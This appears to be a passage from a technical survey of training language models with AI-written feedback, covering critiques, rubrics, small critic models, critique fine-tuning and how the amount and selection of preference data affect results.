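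| Training signal for the reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training of the student | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Correct verdicts | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| Correct verdicts and similarity to human critiques | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| Correct verdicts and key points (EnGRICH) | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

Using key points raised scores by 2 to 3 points on each benchmark, while the simpler reward for resembling a human critique made almost no difference. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers follow their instructions, but the lead there is 18 of 541 prompts and comes from one training run.

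Li and colleagues also kept the 60,000 pairs fixed and varied the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The reward model's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved at each step. Human critiques therefore added something that the labels did not provide. However, the reward model trained only on verdicts did not have Qwen3.7-Max, so some of the improvement could come from that difference.

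### Training the student on explanations

A student can also learn from written feedback without a reward model. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a short explanation of the label to each preference pair. The student learns from the pair through DPO and also learns to write the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,\; y_w \succ y_l)\big]$$

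Here $c$ is the explanation, $y_w \succ y_l$ means the student sees which answer won, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. In the main experiments, the student was Mistral 7B Instruct, and it wrote the explanations itself before training, so they contained no knowledge from a stronger model.

On a dataset called Orca, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% over the SFT model with 9,000 pairs. With explanations added, the student reached the same rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. A student trained on explanations shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the originals, and a student trained on explanations with reversed meanings won 10%. General explanations, such as that an answer was clearer or more concise, led to faster improvement than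 specific ones.

The threefold saving may partly reflect another weak baseline. After ordinary DPO on Orca, the student's answers averaged 2,021 characters, while the preferred answers in the data averaged 784. With explanations, the student's answers averaged 364. Some of the benefit may come from keeping answers from growing too long. An SFT term could also do this, since it partly prevented answers from becoming too short in the Chinese essay study. The test with shuffled explanations shows that irrelevant text does harm, but it doesn't compare explanations with a sensible SFT term.

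A critique can instead help the student write a better answer, which then becomes training data, as in the first stage of *Constitutional AI*. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, turned the idea into a form of reinforcement learning:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. A judge writes a critique.
3. The student reads the critique and tries again.
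4. Training makes good second answers more likely as first answers, when the student has only the original prompt.

When the team left out the last step and just rewarded good answers at both attempts, the student became better at using critiques, but its first answers hardly improved. The first answer matters most because users rarely supply a critique.

The method also depends on what it compares the second attempts with. Suppose the student solves a problem on 20% of first attempts and on 90% of second attempts, after a critique. If training compares eight second attempts with one another, all eight are correct 43% of the time, which leaves no difference to learn from. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, so each correct second attempt gets +0.8. This signal fades only as the student learns to solve the problem without help. Another version trains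 the student to predict the critique. Both versions beat ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the student on written feedback without converting it to a score. Whatever the method, the critic must be capable enough to assess the student's answers. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), an early attempt to use a critic during reinforcement learning, notes that the critic cannot be very small, and that the student's answers become harder for a fixed critic to assess as they improve.

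### Rubrics as reusable critiques

Writing a new critique for every answer is expensive. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, written in advance, that a judge can apply to any number of answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the judge's score for the answer on that criterion. A rubric for the question about South Africa's president might give three points for naming Ramaphosa and one for indicating how recent the information is.

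In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), o3-mini and GPT-4o used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. Smaller models then trained on scores based on these criteria. The smaller models thus learned from the stronger models' knowledge through the criteria, without copying any answers.

A model can use a small set of criteria to make many judgements. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on about 320 prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each, curated by experts. The student wrote about 12,800 answers over 50 training steps, and Gemini 3 Flash judged them for about $12. That is roughly 95,000 verdicts from fewer than 2,400 criteria. The student's average score on 81 other prompts rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, though this probably overstates the gain because the team used the same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. The student's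 training score peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then declined, so reusing the criteria more often did not keep helping.

Rubrics can also introduce new errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges often award points for a criterion when the answer lacks the required information. Correcting one such award can change whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Adding up points also loses information, since an answer that meets one two-point criterion gets the same reward as one that meets two one-point criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, accounting for how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score on four sets of rubrics by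 1.7 points.

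## Training a small model to write critiques

Researchers also train a small model to write critiques to replace an expensive critic, to help another model revise its answers, or to make the small model itself better at solving problems.

An arithmetic mistake shows how these purposes differ. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem in which the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. One model's solution correctly finds that the cube of the speed is 2,048, but then gives the speed as 12. The right answer is about 12.7, since 12³ is 1,728.

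A vague critique might read "The method is good, but check the calculations", while a precise one might read "The last step is wrong: 12³ is 1,728, so the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7".

| Purpose of training | What the student learns from the vague critique | What it learns from the precise critique |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a large critic | To write feedback that would suit almost any solution | To find the faulty step and show why it is wrong |
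| Improving revisions | That general advice earns little reward, if the reviser repeats the mistake | That identifying the error earns more |
| Solving problems | Almost no mathematics | To check a cube root by cubing it |

### A cheaper critic

The simplest way to train a small critic is SFT on a large model's critiques. *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023), an early example, trained 7B and 13B Llama 2 Chat models to criticise other models' explanations of their answers to science and common-sense questions. Each critique states the main flaw, assigns it to one of eight types, makes a general and a specific suggestion, and scores the explanation from 0 to 5.

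GPT-4 wrote the training critiques. The student models trained first on 2,032 unchecked critiques, then on 1,640 that crowdworkers had rated as good. They finished with two passes over 198 critiques that two of the researchers had checked and, where necessary, rewritten.

Crowdworkers then rated critiques of explanations for 270 new questions. They considered 92% of GPT-4's critiques good, compared with 82% for the 13B model and 75% for the 7B model. Both small models identified the type of flaw about as well as GPT-4, agreeing with annotators 84% of the time against GPT-4's 81%. Their critiques probably got lower ratings because they were worse at explaining the flaw or suggesting a remedy. The results don't show how much the order of the training data contributed.

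Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, tried to improve the critiques before training a model on them. In their method, MultiCritique, four models separately list the flaws in an answer. GPT-4 then assesses each item, drops or corrects the faulty ones and merges the rest. The team collected 32,100 critiques this way, covering a weak, an average and a strong answer to each of 10,700 prompts.

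To test whether merging helped, they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on either the merged critiques or a single model's critiques. GPT-4 rated the student's critiques from 1 to 10, and five other models used the critiques to revise answers in math and coding.

| Source of training critiques | Rated quality of the student's critiques | Revised answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four models, merged | 5.17 | 20.9% |
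| GPT-4 | 5.07 | 18.4% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 5.01 | 19.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 4.89 | 17.7% |
| InternLM2 20B | 4.84 | 17.5% |

Merging raised the rated quality by only 0.1 points over GPT-4's critiques alone, and GPT-4 did both the merging and the rating. The gain in correct revisions is better evidence, though also small. The student also learned to prepare for each critique by describing the task, setting out criteria and, outside mathematics and coding, writing a reference answer, which seems to have mattered more than merging. Without this preparation, rated quality fell from 5.71 to 5.12 in a separate experiment, and correct revisions from 19.3% to 13.9%.

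The student's critiques improved with more training examples, but the gains levelled off beyond about 12,000. Training on critiques of weak, average and strong answers together worked better than training on critiques of answers at one quality level. UltraFeedback has about eight times as many critiques as MultiCritique, but a student trained on UltraFeedback's critiques reached a rated quality of only 4.42.

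### Critiques that lead to better revisions

SFT trains a student to reproduce useful and useless critiques alike. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead reward each critique according to what happens when another model uses it. Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO), has four steps:

1. A model answers a prompt.
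2. The critic writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The first model revises its answer five times using each critique.
4. A judge compares each revision with the original answer, in both orders of presentation.

A critique's utility is the share of its ten verdicts that favour the revision, with a tie counting as half. The precise critique of the sail solution might have a utility of 0.9 and the vague one 0.3. RCO sets a target probability for each critique with the same formula that underlies DPO, using the utility as the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and these are the only two critiques, equally likely at first, the precise critique's target is about 1.5 times its original probability, and the vague one's is a little under half its original probability. RCO uses the size of the difference in utility, whereas DPO would use only which critique ranks higher.

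Yu, Xiang and colleagues compared RCO with DPO trained on a judge's preferences between critiques. Qwen2.5 72B was the judge for both methods, but for RCO it assessed revisions instead of critiques. The table shows results for a critic based on Llama 3 8B, averaged over five models that revised their own answers. GPT-4 provided the preferences in the first column.

| Critic | Revision preferred to first answer | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
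|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before revision | – | 52.5% | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| None, revision without a critique | 72.6% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Untrained | 75.8% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| Trained on judged critique quality | 72.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| RCO | 84.3% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 32.3% |

For all five critics the team trained, RCO beat training on judged quality by 4.6 to 11.4 points on the preference measure. RCO uses far more judging, at 40 comparisons per answer, but it kept its lead when the team cut this to four, so the extra judging is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

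A second attempt without any critique accounts for 12 of the 29 points gained on GSM8K. Utility doesn't subtract this effect, so a critique's utility can include improvement the reviser would have made anyway. A critique that only states the correct answer can also have high utility. Such a critique is useful if the critic is right, but some of the gain may come from critics solving the problem for the reviser.

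Human evaluators compared the two trained critics on 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and that of the critic trained on judged quality in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revised answers, at 47.5% against 27%, so people do not always prefer the more useful critique. According to Yu, Xiang and colleagues, training on judged quality produced thorough critiques with vague suggestions. In dialogue, however, evaluators preferred that critic's critiques and revisions to RCO's.

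Other work supports training critics by reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewards correct verdicts in a first stage and adds a reward for helpful critiques in a second. Another model's accuracy was 7.11 points higher on average with a 3-billion-parameter critic trained this way than with a critic trained by SFT. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger model, though poor critiques reduce the benefit.

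### Learning to solve problems by criticising solutions

In critique fine-tuning, the student reads a question and a solution and learns to write a stronger model's critique of the solution. After training, it answers questions without writing a critique first. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 questions from educational websites, about two-thirds of them in mathematics. The solutions came with the dataset, and GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques, judged only about 56% of them correct.

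The baseline for comparison was SFT on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had approved or written. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Copying answers GPT-4o approved | Copying GPT-4o's answers | Writing GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

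Training on critiques beat the better kind of copying by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, but excluding them raises the leads slightly, to 4.6, 11.2 and 7.1 points. Copying GPT-4o's answers left Qwen2.5 7B slightly worse than before training, so copying was a weak baseline for that model. It helped Qwen2.5-Math 7B a great deal, but training on critiques helped more.

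Training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on critiques about as long as ordinary answers still gave 55.2%, so longer training texts don't explain the result. The strength of the critic mattered more. Critiques from the smaller GPT-4o mini gave 52.0%, five points less than GPT-4o's but slightly more than copying GPT-4o's answers. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also found an advantage for a stronger critic. After one round of self-correction, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques solved 40.0% of a competition's 30 problems, compared with 33.3% for one trained on its own critiques, a difference of only two problems.

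Training made the student better at solving problems, but it was still an unreliable critic of its own work. Wang, Yue and Chen had the trained Qwen2.5-Math model check its solutions and try again, up to eight times, whenever it found a mistake. It scored 77.9% on MATH this way, compared with 78.8% when it answered directly with the same degree of randomness. It sometimes approved wrong solutions and rejected correct ones.

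### Hundreds of critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues then tried critique fine-tuning on the sail problem alone. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models each critiqued every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained for training. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average on six mathematics tests. These tests differ slightly from those in the earlier study.

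| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Copying 600 correct solutions to the sail problem | 22.9% |
| Copying about 40,900 solutions from a full dataset | 28.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the sail problem | 40.2% |
| Writing 600 critiques of solutions to the sail problem | 42.2% |

The gain of 14.9 points is probably too high, because other researchers evaluated the untrained model more carefully and found that it scored 32.2%, which would still leave a gain of 10 points. On the five tests common to both studies, training on the 600 critiques gave scores within 1 to 4 points of those from the earlier 50,000, although models stronger than GPT-4o wrote some of the 600.

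A single problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out abilities that Qwen2.5-Math already had. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 4.2 points from the same method. Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results with students that already reason well, and cite evidence that even random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math models. The training data was also varied, with 100 solutions to the problem drawn from ten models. When all 100 came from a single model, the average fell to about 38%.

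### Critiques of an agent's actions

More recent work extends the idea to agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B review each step a student took in customer-service and online-shopping tasks. For every wrong step, it wrote a critique and a corrected action. Students that learned to write only the critiques beat those that learned only the corrections in all eight combinations of student and task. The average lead was 5.0 points, but one combination contributed nearly half of the total lead, and the median was about 3. A critique can also reveal the right action, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of explaining a mistake from the effect of correcting it.

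Copying the larger model's complete attempts had less predictable effects. In customer service, it worked better than training on critiques and corrections for two of the three smaller students. In online shopping, it cut their success rates to 15–19%, lower than before training, because they kept searching without buying anything.

A student can also learn from its own explanations, without a stronger critic. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding model only on its explanations of what had gone right or wrong in its attempts. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 44.2% to 49.2% of the 500 tasks. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems reached 48.0%, too close to show that either method is better. Hiding the final test result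 when the model wrote its explanations made no difference to the score, perhaps because the model had already run its own tests during each attempt.

### How to check a critique

Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, which suggests a true rate between 11 and 33%. Some critiques rejected valid work and others missed errors. One approved a wrong solution to the equation $\frac{43}{5}x^2 + 5x + \frac{28}{5} = 0$. Checking a critique can be as hard as solving the problem, and the paper's own correction of this one is also wrong. It gives the roots as $(-25 \pm 5i\sqrt{213})/86$, but they are $(-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$.

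A training example for the sail problem has a similar fault. Its critique marks the answer of 12 miles per hour as correct, based on a calculation that gives 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 as 32 instead of 27. Wang, Nie and colleagues had removed 43 of the original 700 critiques as incorrect or inconsistent, yet they present this one as an example of their data. Training on the sail problem still gave the best results of the four problems they tried, so critique fine-tuning can evidently work despite some false critiques, but a model trained to replace a larger critic would learn to repeat the errors.

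The simplest check compares the critic's verdict with a known answer. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) discards training examples in which the critic and an automatic checker disagree about the final answer. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards the student for a correct verdict instead of training it to copy a critique's text. With a reliable reference answer, either approach would penalise the approval of 12, but neither would distinguish the vague critique from the precise one, because both critiques find fault with the solution.

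Revisions can show that difference, and Lan and colleagues use them to check preferences between critiques. Four small models each revise the answer eight times after each critique, and the method keeps a pair only if the revisions after the preferred critique score higher on average. Reinforcement learning raised the student's rated critique quality from 5.71 to 6.07 with this filter and lowered it to 4.84 without it. However, the result of such a check depends on the revisers, since a model that can find the mistake by itself or that ignores feedback will do equally well after either critique.

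A critic can also improve on one measure but not another. Reinforcement learning raised GPT-4's rating of Lan and colleagues' critic on step-by-step mathematics from 4.64 to 5.70, but the share of correct revisions in mathematics and coding stayed at 19.3%.

Giving the critic reliable information can prevent some errors before anyone has to check for them. In Zeng and colleagues' main experiments, the critic, Gemma 4 31B, was given the correct actions and the criteria for success, but the students were not. Removing this information lowered three students' success in customer service by an average of 7.5 points. Two of them then did worse than students trained only on corrected actions from a fully informed expert.

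## How results change with the amount of feedback

The makers of a feedback dataset can enlarge it by adding prompts, collecting more answers to each prompt, forming more pairs from existing answers, or having the judge assess the same answers again. Papers may describe any of these as more data, but the four methods differ in cost and in what the student learns from them.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge has scored every answer once, and each prompt supplies one pair for training.

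| Change | New answers to write | New scores to buy | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more prompts | 40,000 | 40,000 | New tasks and topics |
| Eight answers per prompt | 40,000 | 40,000 | A better preferred answer and more choice of what to reject |
| All six possible pairs per prompt | 0 | 0 | More comparisons between answers the judge has already ranked |
| A second score for every answer | 0 | 40,000 | Fewer random errors |

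### More prompts

*Tulu 3* (2024) tested several of these changes separately. Its 8-billion-parameter model learned from 271,409 preference pairs. The team made most of them with UltraFeedback's method, using an updated pool of models to write the answers and GPT-4o to score them. They then paired each prompt's best answer with a random lower-scoring one. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, GPT-4o's scores cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per pair. DPO then took ten hours on eight GPUs.

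Results improved on several benchmarks as the team added new prompts. The final mix also beat UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, by an average of 1.8 points for the 8B student and 3.3 points for the 70B one. Size explains only part of this lead, because students also improved when the team kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and other public datasets but replaced the answers and labels with ones from its own pipeline.

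Prompts that had not been used in the student's SFT gave a slightly higher average score than 100,000 prompts from the same sources that had been used. But adding unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to the best mix for the 8B student lowered its average from 62.3 to 61.6. Preference pairs written for mathematics and coding did not improve even those skills.

*Olmo 3* treats the size of the preference dataset as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. It tests several sizes and finds that stopping early is important for good results.

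### Why each addition helps less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for how much a student gains from a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

$K$ is how far the student may move from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The formula comes from treating training as a search for the best answer. In the simplest version, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so it improves very slowly as $N$ grows.

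If $K$, the limit on how far the student can move, is large enough, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 12%, and going on to a million raises it by another 10%. Doubling the gain achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take $10^{16}$ comparisons. If $K$ is too small, extra comparisons add nothing. For example, $K = 9.2$ already limits the gain at about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, so a team that collects more labels may also have to raise $K$.

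To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains and fitted much better than a straight line or a square root of $M$. It also held when the labels were noisy. But the answers all came from 1,000 prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of new subjects.

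### More answers to the same prompt

Sampling more answers per prompt lets a team choose better preference pairs, but with the usual way of choosing them, more answers don't reliably produce a better student. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B students write between 5 and 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. Following the usual method, they scored the answers with a reward model and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. As the number of answers grew, the students' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell.

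The team then tried other pairings. For each prompt, they found the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores and picked seven answers: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They tested the 21 possible pairings on four students. The best pairing was usually the answers two standard deviations above and below the mean. With it, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than with the highest and lowest answers. Pairing two good answers, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%.

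Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that the student model can recognise it without learning much about quality.

Their practical recipe uses the worst of five randomly chosen answers as the rejected answer and the best of the full set as the preferred one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, though if scores were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 below. Results still improved for all four students as the number of answers rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one student after 100.

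The improvement is small for the number of answers it requires. With 400 answers per prompt, the recipe gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual pairing. But another team had already reported 48.2% for the usual pairing with only five answers. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 200 is 2.7, so most of the benefit comes from the first 100 answers.

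### More pairs from the same answers

UltraFeedback has four answers for each of its 64,000 prompts. Four answers make six possible pairs, so the dataset can yield about 383,000 pairs. Tülu 3's developers trained student models on versions of the dataset with 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest version gave about the same average result as the smallest, with slightly lower scores on AlpacaEval and on tests of reading and school mathematics.

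This is expected when the pairs come from scores. Once GPT-4o has scored four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, those scores determine the labels of all six pairs. The extra pairs give the student more comparisons, but they add no new judgement from GPT-4o, and they make any scoring mistake count several times. If GPT-4o wrongly gave one answer the 2, that answer is rejected in three pairs.

### More judgements of the same pair

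Labelling the same pair of answers repeatedly can show how close the preference is, but it takes many labels. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers pairs on which between 30 and 70% of labels would favour the first answer. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the share and the confidence required.

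Lin and colleagues instead recommend dropping pairs whose two responses have similar scores. They train a first reward model on all the data, use it to score both responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with large gaps. To check that the gap reflects how clear a preference is, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the filtered data also led to better students, despite having fewer pairs to learn from.

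Labelling new pairs is also usually a better use of a judge than labelling the same pair repeatedly. Suppose 22% of labels are wrong at random. Three labels on three different close pairs are then worth 0.94 clean labels, by the earlier formula for information lost to noise. A majority vote of three labels on one pair is wrong about 12% of the time and is worth 0.57. Voting is better if writing two new answers costs more than about 1.5 times as much as judging them. Both values assume independent errors, and repeated labels don't correct a consistent bias.

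Averaging several scores for each answer can make the data worse. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9. A student trained on data selected with the model's single most likely score did 1.9 points better, on average, than one trained on data selected with the mean of five randomly sampled scores. The single-score method also needed only a fifth as many scores. The researchers attribute the difference to sampling noise, but averaging should reduce noise. Another possible reason is that averaging breaks ties, so pairs of answers with almost no difference in quality enter the training data.

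### The case for volume

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest experiment with preference data so far. It started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used 26 million of them, selected in two stages, to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, using search engines, language models and code execution where these helped. They made the final decision themselves.
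2. A reward model learned from AI-labelled pairs, and the team tested it on the human-checked ones.
3. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, such as four at 60% and one at 90%.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and the next round began.

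The second stage was automated. The best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining pairs, and language models relabelled those where its prediction differed from the original label. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a further check, which about 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

The team compared curated and uncurated data using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point. With curated data, the score rose throughout training and rose most in the second stage, when the team added the most data.

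The curated sets were smaller than the uncurated ones, so the difference cannot come from size. The team also used curation to identify which labels to reverse. When they reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs back, the 8B reward model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

A test on the first round suggests that human involvement was essential. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points over the starting data, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with giving them no examples. Many of the public pairs already had AI labels, so a second AI judgment may have added little.

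Even here, most of the 16 million pairs added relatively little. An 8B reward model trained on 1.8% of them, or about 290,000, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The main results are for reward models, which need to recognise quality in many kinds of text, so a student that learns directly from pairs may need fewer.

### The case for selection

He et al. kept the dataset at 14,000 pairs and changed how they built it. Their student model was the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Each row in the table adds one change to those above it, and the average covers five benchmarks.

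| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 40.4 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 42.2 |
| Moderate gap between the two scores | 42.6 |
| High scores for the preferred answers | 44.0 |
| One answer from the student, one from another model | 44.6 |
| Prompts on which different models' scores vary little | 45.7 |

Selection and simpler scoring together added 5.3 points, almost as much as the 6.3 points that ordinary preference training had already added. The gain was 6.8 to 8.7 points, on a 100-point scale, on the three benchmarks where a language model grades the answers, but only 1.6 and 2.3 points on the two with fixed answers, so some of it may reflect style.

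More elaborate instructions for the judge didn't help. A student averaged 40.3 when the judge was asked to compare two answers, follow detailed guidelines and explain its judgment, compared with 43.5 when the judge was simply asked to score one answer.

Preference pairs with one answer from the student worked well only if that answer was sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. When it was always rejected, the student's average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, slightly below its score before training. SODA succeeds with pairs in which the student's answer is always rejected, but its preferred answers all come from a much stronger teacher.

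The judge scored far more answers than the 14,000 training pairs contain, because it scored several answers to every prompt, including prompts and answers that the selection then discarded. He and colleagues also didn't compare their pairs with a much larger ordinary dataset, so their result shows the value of selection at a given dataset size but not how much data it can replace.

### Choosing which answers to compare

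In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured that saving by choosing which pairs of answers the judge would label. Thirty open models answer each prompt. A small reward model predicts the quality of each answer and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and a selection rule uses these to pick two answers for the judge. The reward model then learns from the new labels and helps choose the next batch.

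The team compared several rules on UltraFeedback's prompts, again with Tülu 3 8B SFT as the student. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained model. The student's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the last column shows a separate reward model's gain on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Student | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
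| UltraFeedback's method | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Two answers that both look strong (DTS) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The strongest answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

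The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to choose pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. Students trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than students trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's method or by the rules that favour strong answers. Reward models needed more variety, and took about 40,000 pairs to do as well as they did with the full original dataset. About half of DRTS's gain for the student came from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also raised the school mathematics score by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random selection.

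DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option with as few comparisons as possible. They do this well, but they produce poor training data because, as the search narrows, they mostly compare one excellent answer with another. If two answers differ by 0.2 in reward, the Bradley-Terry model gives the better one only a 55% chance of winning, so the label is nearly random. With a gap of 3, the chance is 95%. Training on two excellent answers also teaches the student to avoid one of them.

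These results fit the earlier evidence on gaps between answers, but the papers disagree about how bad the rejected answer should be. He and colleagues found that training on pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 points out of 9 gave results 5.4 points higher on average than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. Xiao and colleagues also advise against using the very worst answer, but Melikidze and colleagues got good results from pairing the best and worst of 30. Their answers came from 30 different models, whereas Xiao and colleagues took theirs from one student model, whose worst attempts may be broken. Both Xiao's and Melikidze's teams got poor results from near-ties between good answers. In He and colleagues' tests, however, pairs that differed by only 1 point did just 1.3 points worse than those with a moderate gap, and about 4 points better than those with a wide one.

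Choosing pairs this way reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of answers that must be written. Thirty answers to each of 60,000 prompts come to 1.8 million, and the judge evaluates only 120,000 of them. That makes sense if the judge is a medical expert, but if the judge is a cheap model, writing the answers may cost more than the method saves. For DPO, the size rule in the last row did slightly better without a judge, but it did much worse for reward models and for two other training methods, IPO and SimPO.

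### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. Judging has since become much cheaper:

- *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reports paying about $34,000 for GPT-4 to judge five student answers to each of 100,000 prompts, or about 7 cents per answer.
- Tülu 3's bill later that year works out at roughly 1 cent per answer.
- In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged about 12,800 answers for $12, or a tenth of a cent each.

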